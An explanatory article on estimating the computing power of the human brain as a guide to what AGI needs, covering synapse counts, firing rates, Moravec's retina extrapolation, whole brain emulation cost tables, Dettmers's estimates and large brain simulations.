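# Brain-scale computing as a resource estimate for AGI: from one brain to a network of a billion

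## Neurons, synapses and computer operations: what the estimates count

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about the full range of intellectual work a person can. Nobody knows in advance how much computing power such a system needs. One long-standing way to guess is to measure the activity of the human brain, which already does this work, and convert it into computer operations. Estimates of what AGI needs range from a single brain's worth of computing, which one modern chip may supply, to billions of brains' worth spread over a worldwide network. Part of this gap reflects uncertainty about the brain, but much of it arises because the estimates were made to answer different questions.

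### Neurons, synapses and impulses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own down a long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a nerve impulse, or "spike") along the axon to its many endings. Most endings meet another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a tiny gap, where the impulse can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that change as a single number, the synaptic weight, and much of learning consists of changes in these weights. Most brain estimates count synaptic events, where one event is the arrival of one impulse at one synapse.

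The usual estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. It comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who turned tissue from four men's brains into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reworked the statistics and concluded that four brains are only enough to place the average between about 73 and 99 billion, with 95% confidence. A second team applied the same method to five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference in age, sex or brain weight. The dispute matters little for computing estimates, which depend mainly on the number of synapses, a far less certain figure.

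Synapses are visible only under an electron microscope, so researchers count them in small blocks of tissue and scale up. The direct counts cover the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Tang and colleagues found an average of 164 trillion synapses in five young men (*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, 2001). Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues reported about 150 trillion (*Aging and the human neocortex*, 2003). The textbook range for the whole brain is 10^14 to 10^15, which assumes 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

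The lower part of that range has better support. A popular figure of 7 × 10^14 synapses multiplies 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suspects is a mistake. The source quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives 7,000 as the average for the roughly 20 billion neurons of the neocortex, and there is no good reason to apply it to the other neurons, which are the large majority. AI Impacts' extrapolation from the neocortex gives between 1.8 × 10^14 and 3.2 × 10^14.

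### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of 10 or even 100. The brain very probably doesn't have enough energy to sustain such averages.

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates how many impulses the cortex's energy supply can sustain. It converts the glucose used by the human cortex into molecules of ATP, which supply energy to cells, then subtracts the energy needed for general upkeep and for holding neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage. This leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 ATP molecules a minute for impulses, or 13% of the cortex's total energy use. Reversing the effects of each impulse takes about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, so the remaining energy is enough for an average of 0.16 impulses per second in each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons.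 Adjusting every uncertain input to reduce the energy needed for impulses raised the result only to 0.94. On the central figures, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the entire brain normally consumes.

*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, reports that impulses use less energy than the classic budgets assumed, while the recycling of chemicals at the synapse may use more. The lower figure for impulses would raise Lennie's sustainable rate. But the rate would less than double even if impulses travelled along the cell without using energy, because in Lennie's budget more than half the energy for each impulse is used at the receiving synapses.

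Electrode recordings provide a second line of evidence, but they pick up busy cells and miss quiet ones. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that this inflates firing rates about tenfold. Even so, most recordings from living human cortex show low firing rates. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, a review of such recordings, gives 0.1 to 1.4 impulses per second as typical, though some studies report 4 to 7. AI Impacts estimates 0.1 to 2 for the whole brain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the fullest study of the subject, gives most weight to the energy evidence and uses 0.1 to 1.

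The brain uses little power for all this activity. Lennie uses a figure of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for the whole brain, which is equivalent to about 20 watts. Other published values range from 12 watts (*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*) to 15–25 watts (*Human Brain/Cloud Interface*).

### Counting a computer's work

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second. People discussing AI hardware often confuse the two.

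A current data-centre AI chip performs on the order of 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision (16 bits or fewer per number). Carlsmith's central guess for one human brain is also 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes it a convenient size for a "brain-equivalent". Low precision is probably good enough for the comparison, because most of the studies Carlsmith cites put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits or less, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would do.

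Two quantities need separate names:

- *Running compute* is the rate, in FLOP/s, needed to operate a finished system at human speed.
- *Training compute* is the total, in FLOP, spent on producing that system by learning.

Training a system takes far more computation than using it once, because the system learns by running many times while an algorithm adjusts it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would label the picture in a hundred-thousandth of a second and finish the training in just under three hours.

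These estimates don't require the brain to perform floating-point operations. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* raises the worry that rating a nervous system in FLOP/s may be a mismeasurement, and it would be if the rating described what neurons literally do. Carlsmith asks only what rate would be enough for a computer with the right software to do the brain's tasks. That question can have an answer even if brains and chips work in entirely different ways. But it leaves out memory and data movement, either of which can limit a real machine before arithmetic does.

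### The basic multiplication

Most estimates that start from the brain's wiring use one formula:

running compute = synapses × impulses per second × FLOP per synaptic event

The last term is the least settled. The simplest argument for setting it at 1 FLOP is that an arriving impulse changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which a computer can reproduce with one addition. A more detailed model tracks how the response rises and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith reviews, budgeted 40 FLOP per event for that alone.

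| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Impulses per second, on average | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Running compute (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 4 × 10^16 | 4,000 |

The product spans more than three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because the uncertainties in the inputs multiply, although no single input looks wildly uncertain. It reaches its extremes only if every input errs in the same direction. With the measured values for the neocortex, 164 trillion synapses and 0.16 impulses per second, the count is about 2.6 × 10^13 synaptic events per second. AI Impacts' figures for the whole brain, including its rough average of 0.29 impulses per second, give 5 to 9 × 10^13. At one FLOP per event, the best-supported numbers therefore fall below 10^14 FLOP/s. Justifying a much higher figure requires arguing that each event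 needs more arithmetic.

Older estimates were often higher because they assumed higher firing rates. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 impulses per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. With an average of one impulse per second, the result would be a hundred times lower. Carlsmith lists nine estimates of this type, from 10^12 to 10^17, and attributes most of the variation to the assumed synapse counts and firing rates. The estimates' rough agreement is weak evidence because they share a method and would all be wrong if synaptic events were the wrong thing to count.

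The formula also assumes that busy neurons have about as many outgoing synapses as quiet ones, because it multiplies total synapses by the average firing rate per neuron. Firing is very uneven. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a 2013 paper, describes cells that fire 500 times a second, others that stay silent for ten seconds or more, and a small minority that produces most of the impulses. If that minority has more outgoing synapses, the true count of events is higher than the formula gives.

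### Parameters are closer to synapses than to neurons

The size of an AI model normally means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and these are closer to the brain's synapses than to its neurons. Most parameters in an artificial neural network are weights on the connections between units. Each weight fixes how strongly one unit affects another, as a synaptic weight does in the brain. The nearest counterpart of a neuron is the unit itself, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. People often compare parameters with neurons instead, which makes a model with 86 billion parameters look brain-sized because the brain has 86 billion neurons. But the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so the model is smaller by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 10,000.

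Comparing parameters to synapses is better, but still loose. A parameter normally stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse keeps changing and often fails to release its chemicals when an impulse arrives. The number of parameters also doesn't determine how much arithmetic a system does. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and uses about 10^10 FLOP to process a picture, well over a hundred operations per parameter, because it applies the same small filters all over the image. A synapse in the brain has only one event every one to ten seconds at the average rates above. Parameter and synapse counts give some indication of how much a system can store, but estimating the compute needed to run it takes a separate calculation.

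### Four different questions

"How much computing power does human-level AI need?" can mean at least four things.

A brain simulation copies the brain's mechanism, and the most ambitious version, whole brain emulation, would copy a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behavior. The computation required depends on how detailed the simulation is. Many simulations recalculate every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not an impulse has arrived. If each synapse is updated a thousand times a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses require 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. That is thousands of times the number of synaptic events, and each update may take many FLOP.

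If the goal is to match what a brain can do, only the results count. A program may write equally good code or reach the same diagnosis by a method the brain doesn't use. A brain-based figure therefore shows at most that some amount of computing is enough, and the minimum could be far lower.

The compute needed to train a system that matches the brain is a total in FLOP, so it cannot be compared directly with a rate in FLOP/s. One brain-equivalent running for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, but a learning system might need much more or much less than a year's worth. Low running costs do not help anyone who cannot afford to train the software.

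Replacing the work of everyone alive would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, assuming one brain-equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s for each of about eight billion people. Proposals for a network of billions of brain-sized machines address this goal. The first AGI would not need all that hardware. Its developers would have to train the system only once and could then copy it, so running eight billion copies at once would multiply the hardware needed to run the system but not the computation needed to train it.

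## Scaling up from the retina: Hans Moravec's estimate

Nobody knows how much arithmetic a synaptic event is equivalent to, so multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rates isn't enough to estimate the brain's computing power. In the 1980s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided this problem by starting with the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job computers could already do. He worked out how much computing that job required, then multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina. This method assumes that the retina is a fair sample of the brain.

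Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his work on robot vision in the early 1970s convinced him that the laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly slow. Most AI researchers disagreed. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits. He arrived at about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the machines AI researchers were using.

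### The calculation

The retina does more than detect light. Behind its light-sensitive cells are layers of neurons that process the image before it leaves the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one carries a report on one patch of the image, indicating differences in brightness across the patch (an edge) or over time (movement). Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, puts the retina's output at about ten such million-point images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

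10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec writes this as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). An instruction is one basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result. That isn't quite a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec takes to be about 100,000 times that of the retina. The whole brain therefore comes to:

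10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second is a tenth of a brain-equivalent. He assumed the brain has 100 billion neurons, so the estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he concedes is probably too few to simulate a neuron. The estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

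Moravec checks his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one-thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a brain estimate ten times lower would have fitted the match equally well with an efficiency of one-third. The check therefore supports the estimate only weakly.

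### Why the figure rose tenfold

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) had put the brain at 10^13 operations per second. Both texts used 10^9 for the retina and differed only in the multiplier. Moravec says he first scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Using the neuron count alone would have given an even lower figure. The 1998 paper lists 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, Moravec also compared the two by weight, using only the 0.02 gram of the retina that does the processing.

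| Basis of comparison | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain (instructions per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, with the 1998 paper's counts | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Ratio implied by the 1988 estimate | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| Weight | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Volume | 100,000 | 10^14 |

The choice of measure changes the estimate by two orders of magnitude. Scaling by volume credits an average brain neuron with 1,000 instructions per second, but a retinal neuron with only 10.

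Moravec defended scaling by volume in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges with his readers. He argued that two small neurons take the same materials and energy as one neuron twice as large, so evolution should maximise useful computation per unit of volume rather than per cell. A large neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computation as dozens of small ones. This is a reasonable argument for using volume instead of cell count, but it doesn't establish that every cubic millimetre of brain does the same amount of computation.

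### Is the retina typical?

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is representative of the brain. The retina is highly optimised, with a repetitive layout, and has to be nearly flat to work. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which might pack in much more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer counterpart for one. He added that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival and the retina must be so thin. In that case, 10^14 is too high. But he said the figure could also be too low, since other parts of the brain don't need to be transparent and this may have allowed better designs there.

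Moravec argues for the extrapolation in *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay from 2000. The visual cortex continues the retina's work by weighing possible orientations and colours at every point of the image, and efficient vision programs also need over 100 calculations for each of these judgements. Most of the brain remains mysterious, but its other neurons seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. This argument extends the sample from the retina to a sizeable part of the cortex, but it provides little evidence about regions whose function nobody could write down as a program.

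In a discussion on Serendip Studio, a science education site, the biologist Paul Grobstein objected that Moravec had estimated the computing power needed for only one of the retina's many tasks. If the retina does more than detect edges and movement, a program that does only those two things needs less computing power than a full replacement. Moravec's method deals better with speculation about hidden machinery inside neurons, because anything that machinery contributes must show up in the retina's output. When one commentator suggested that tiny tubes within each cell might raise the estimate a hundredfold, Moravec could answer that a computer already matched the known results without them. That answer depends on the list of known results being complete. Carlsmith's 2020 report returns to the retina with newer models of it.

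The retina figure has some outside support. The count of synaptic events based on AI Impacts' numbers also came to just under 10^14, and the two calculations share almost no inputs. The agreement is less impressive because the retina method had produced 10^13 ten years earlier.

### Kurzweil's higher figure

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised a figure of about 10^16 calculations per second, which often appears beside Moravec's as if it came from the same method. The derivation in Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, is a count of connections:

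10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil's figure of 200 impulses per second is probably far above the average firing rate that the brain's energy supply could sustain. At one impulse per second, his estimate falls to 10^14, the same as Moravec's. So the gap between their estimates isn't evidence that the retina method misses most of what the brain does.

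### The dates, and what happened

Moravec turned his estimates into dates by plotting how much computation a fixed sum of money had bought since about 1900 and extending the curve. In *Mind Children*, he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In his 1998 paper, he raised the target to 10^14 but kept the 2030 date for cheap machines because the price of computation had been falling faster than he had expected.

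McCarthy, an opponent of Moravec's, reviewed the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he described the extrapolations of computer power as "rather dull, though not inaccurate", but he wanted Moravec to be franker about wishful thinking.

The hardware arrived on time or early. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. For the personal computer, *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) uses the RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 that performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is eight times the 1988 target and just short of the 1998 one. The card cost $2,000 to $4,000 when the review appeared, and the lower price is under $1,000 in 1988 dollars. The comparison somewhat overstates what the card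 can do, since it reaches that speed only on arithmetic it can do in parallel, and its memory is far smaller than the 100 terabits Moravec also thought necessary.

Moravec's 2010 date was for a machine powerful enough to run human-level AI, though some readers treat it as a failed prediction of the AI itself. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use a rare twenty-million-dollar computer to produce one artificial human when millions of real humans were available. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. His dates for the intelligence itself were later and varied. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots with most human abilities in 2030–2040, while in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

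Moravec's nearer-term forecasts about robots are a fairer test, and they were wrong. *The Universal Robot* describes a first generation, due in 2000–2010, that would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, using a computer that performs 10^9 operations per second. High-end desktop computers had reached that speed by the end of the 1990s, but no such robots followed. Either the software was much harder to write than Moravec thought, or the jobs needed far more computing than he had estimated.

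### Does enough hardware bring the software?

Moravec's best argument for this comes from the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the machines available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which on his scale is barely enough for an insect. The early laboratories had the largest computers available. As funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, they bought cheaper machines, which cancelled out the progress in hardware. After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. If AI researchers had been trying to get human performance from insect-level computing power, their thirty years of disappointing results were not evidence of what would happen on adequate hardware.

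The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether progress in AI generally followed computing power. Chess, vision and speech had improved with faster machines, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing speed. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by the amount of knowledge in a program, and he saw no particular reason for progress on those to follow improvements in hardware. If computing power did set the pace, he added, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

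Moravec's position was more moderate than it first appears. He thought hardware was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, but that other bottlenecks would appear if it suddenly became abundant. He imagined 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS workstations, computing costs that halve each year, and a target of 10^14 instructions per second. Ordinary workstations would reach the target in year 20. Dismissing all but ten researchers and spending the money on machines would bring the date forward to year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

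The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but achieved little. He argued that speed was necessary, but so was the right structure. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. The reply shows that too little hardware can make a task impossible, which Duch had not denied. Moravec relied on evolution to support the claim that sufficient hardware makes the software findable. He argued that evolution had produced human intelligence by trial and error, through small steps that were each useful, and that engineers could follow a similar path faster while copying some answers from biology.

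Later events supported Moravec's general claim more than his account of how it would come true. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data and computation now do much of what older AI failed to do. Yet in 1991 he had listed neural nets among a series of fads, each of which "bogs down on real problems", and in 1998 he expected more specialised designs to work better for robots. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, Moravec considers AI broadly on track but admits that he wrongly expected programmers to build advanced AI from modules with designed functions, and did not foresee that networks would develop such abilities from data so quickly.

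Predicting the date of AGI from the price of computers has another problem. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) accepts that 1,000 instructions per neuron per second might eventually be enough, once engineers can replace whole groups of neurons with simpler programs. But they may learn how to do that only after building a working system without such shortcuts. The first AGI could then need much more computing than Moravec's figure, and later ones much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has since made a similar point central to his critique of forecasts from biology, arguing that hardware needs depend on knowledge.

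Moravec saw that producing the software would take bigger machines than running it. His 1998 paper describes factory computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one inside a robot, that would process large sets of training examples and copy the results into every robot sold. If the robot's computer performed 10^14 instructions per second, the factory machine would perform 10^17. He based his dates on the price of the robot's computer, so they are estimates of when AGI would be cheap to run, assuming that somebody had already been able to afford the training.

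## Simulating the brain itself: how the level of detail sets the cost

Moravec's estimate was for programs that do the brain's work by whatever method needs the least computing. A more literal approach is to copy the brain by scanning it, recording every neuron and connection, and having a computer calculate how the system changes from moment to moment. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated how much computing this would take at different levels of detail.

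Emulation is attractive because it does not require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. Engineers need a list of the brain's parts, the connections between them, and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. If all of that is right, the copy should think because the original did. Without an understanding of how the brain thinks, however, the engineers need a vast amount of data and computation.

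The computation needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation can leave out. A programmer who emulates an old computer doesn't track the electric currents in its circuits, because only the bits affect the result. The brain may have a similar cut-off, though nobody has shown where it lies. If the chemistry of a synapse affects the rest of the brain only through the strength of the connection, for example, a few numbers could replace the chemistry. Turbulent fluids have no such cut-off, because small eddies change the large ones. If the brain is like that, emulation would fail at any practical level of detail.

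### The cost of each level

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the compute needed to run one human brain by multiplying the number of items a computer must keep up to date by the FLOP per update and the number of updates per second.

| What the model tracks | Items | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
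| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrical compartments | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Chemical concentrations | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

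A model that averages the activity of groups of neurons requires one brain-equivalent of computing. A spiking model represents each neuron and the timing of its impulses. An electrical-compartment model divides each neuron into about 10,000 short segments, each with its own voltage and channels for charged particles, so it can capture signals that start in a dendrite and fade before they reach the cell body. The next levels add the concentrations of about a hundred small molecules in each segment, then about a thousand proteins, then the proteins' forms and locations in the cell.

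A single-molecule model needs so much computation mainly because molecules move so fast. The computer has to recalculate each one 10^15 times a second, a billion times as often as it recalculates the positions of protein complexes. This difference accounts for nine of the thirteen orders of magnitude between the last two rows.

Most rows multiply out correctly, but the inputs for spiking neurons give 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure. The row for electrical compartments is ambiguous, because Sandberg and Bostrom give the computation as 10^3 FLOP "per ms" but then multiply it by 10^4 steps per second. A literal reading of "per ms" gives 10^21 FLOP/s. An appendix to the roadmap puts a similar compartment model at only 1.2 × 10^18, apparently because it treats the computation needed to simulate a millisecond as enough for a whole second. Correcting that gives 1.2 × 10^21.

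The figure for spiking neurons also assumes that the program updates every synapse each millisecond. Updating synapses only when an impulse arrives would take less than 10^15 FLOP/s, at 10 FLOP per synaptic event and AI Impacts' count of events. Updating the 86 billion neurons every millisecond would take about the same again. A model with the same kind of neurons would therefore require under 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total, thousands of times less than 10^19. Learning rules could add to this if synapses also change between impulses.

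In an informal poll, workshop participants put the necessary detail between spiking neurons and chemical concentrations, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, though two thought less detail might be enough and two thought the first emulations might need to track protein complexes. Early emulations may well need more detail than later ones, since engineers won't know which details they can safely leave out until they have a working emulation to experiment on. Emulating a particular person may also take more detail than AGI requires. The roadmap treats a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning ability as a separate, easier target than one that keeps a particular person's memories and skills.

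Sandberg and Bostrom also projected when $1 million would buy enough computing for each level of detail. If the price of supercomputing kept falling at its recent rate, a spiking model would be affordable in 2019 and a compartment model in 2033. If prices instead followed the slower trend for ordinary computers, the dates would be 2042 and 2068.

The 2019 date was too early. The RTX 4090 graphics card came out three years later, and $1 million buys at most 500 of them, which together perform about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s at low precision. But the slower trend was too pessimistic, because it implied that 10^15 FLOP/s would cost $1 million in 2023, when 13 of these cards supplied that much for about $50,000 or less.

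### A neural network inside every neuron: Dettmers's estimate

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers thought the usual counts missed most of what a neuron does. Dettmers (2015) compares each neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that recognises images by sliding small filters across them. Chemicals that cross synapses act as weighted inputs. Dendrites combine inputs that arrive close together in space and time, as a filter does. They can also produce local electrical spikes that amplify the strongest signals, much as a convolutional network keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

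Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AGI, wrote out the multiplication behind the result in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* (2021):

86 billion neurons × 200 steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 × 50 dendritic branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Dettmers considered this a lower bound, because it leaves out gene regulation, signalling by proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells. He estimated that the fastest supercomputer would need 21 doublings to reach it from the 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s it achieved on a benchmark that moves a lot of data. He gave dates of 2037, 2053 or 2078, depending on how long each doubling takes, and thought the last was the most realistic. He attributed the 2037 date to Moore's law, but it requires a doubling every year. The more usual doubling every two years gives 2057.

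Byrnes argues that the multiplication includes unnecessary computation. It pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch of that neuron's dendrites, although most synapses aren't on most branches. A program could process the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches, so the operations for the two steps would be added instead of multiplied. It could also store and update the neuron's current state instead of computing the 25 combinations of past time steps. Most synapses are also idle at any given moment. With these changes, Byrnes's rough recount is 50,000 times lower, though he offers it only as an argument against 10^21, not as his own estimate.

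Two of Dettmers's inputs are doubtful as well. His factor of 10,000 synapses per neuron implies 860 trillion synapses, about four times as many as AI Impacts' extrapolation supports. His own reference figures put the adult brain at about 10 trillion. He chose five time steps because people take roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds, or about 2 to 6 frames of video, to recognise an object. But that is how long the whole visual system takes, so it is weak evidence about how much of its recent past a single dendrite uses.

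Dettmers accepts that simple approximations to the equations for charged particles can reproduce the activity of real neurons with less compute than his method needs. He uses convolution instead because he thinks a network in that form can learn from data and so form something like memories. His total includes the extra compute needed to run a network that can learn, but not the compute needed to train it.

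Dettmers calls it "rather arrogant" to expect algorithms better than the brain's, since evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to optimise an organ that uses so much energy. This is a reason to think the brain is efficient for a machine made of cells, but it doesn't show that a computer must imitate each cell's operations. As a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out, programmers can compute convolutions with mathematical shortcuts that evolution may never have found. To show that AGI is out of reach, Dettmers would need to establish the minimum computation required by any possible method, but he estimated the requirements of only one.

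*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, December 2025) argues from the limits of hardware instead of the complexity of neurons. Dettmers writes that moving data within a computer increasingly takes more resources relative to calculating with it. He thinks graphics chips stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off changes, such as lower-precision arithmetic and faster memory, which are now nearly exhausted. Because steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, he expected scaling to become physically infeasible within a year or two. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, and thinks it is too expensive to collect the data that robots would need to learn it.

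If Dettmers is right about chips, the more detailed simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's table may never be affordable. But a limit on the world's supply of computing doesn't determine how much AGI needs, and the new essay doesn't fix the 2015 calculation.

### What people have simulated

On 27 October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist in San Diego, finished a simulation that took 50 days to compute one second of activity in a network the size of the human brain. Izhikevich reports that the network produced rhythms like those of a living brain, in an account reproduced in Kulchenko's *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*.

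| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | about 10^15 | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| Compartment model, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Spiking model, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | IBM Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |

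These runs provide a rough check on the roadmap's computing estimates. Izhikevich's 27 processors ran at 3 billion cycles per second for 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10^17 cycles for one simulated second. A processor of that period could do at most a few operations per cycle, so the total could be close to the 10^18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom give for spiking neurons.

The 2006 simulation divided each neuron into six compartments and used a machine with a nominal 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It ran slower than real time, which implies about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated second, or about 6 million per synapse. At that rate, simulating 10^15 synapses in real time would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the roadmap's figure for electrical compartments. Both checks count the operations the hardware could have done in the time, which is more than the simulations used, because real programs leave much of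 a machine's capacity idle.

A simulation on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, evidently left most of the machine's arithmetic capacity unused. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), simulating one second of activity in a network about 1% the size of the brain's took 40 minutes. At about 10^16 FLOP/s, the machine could have performed more than 2 million FLOP per synapse for each simulated second, but updating a simple spiking model every millisecond takes only about 10,000. Markus Diesmann, who led the team, expected computers capable of 10^18 FLOP/s to simulate the whole brain at this level of detail within about a decade.

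By 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai had matched the brain's number of neurons, using 14,012 graphics processors to run a spiking model with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The model had only about a quarter of the brain's likely number of synapses.

Other groups are building neuromorphic machines, whose circuits imitate neurons and do most of their work only when an impulse arrives. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, holds up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, far fewer than a human brain has. DeepSouth, an Australian machine due to start up the same year, is designed to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. By AI Impacts' figures, that is at least twice the number of synaptic events per second in a human brain, so DeepSouth would be more than fast enough if simulating a brain only required handling those events.

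### Simulating a brain on home computers

Artificial Intelligence System was an attempt to reach brain scale without a supercomputer. Intelligence Realm, the company behind it, wanted to simulate the human brain in real time, including AGI and artificial consciousness, and claimed to have found how the brain represents knowledge. In September 2007 it announced that it would use BOINC, software that lets volunteers run computations for research projects on their home computers. It first aimed to repeat Izhikevich's simulation and disprove his prediction that nobody could run a brain-sized network in real time before 2016.

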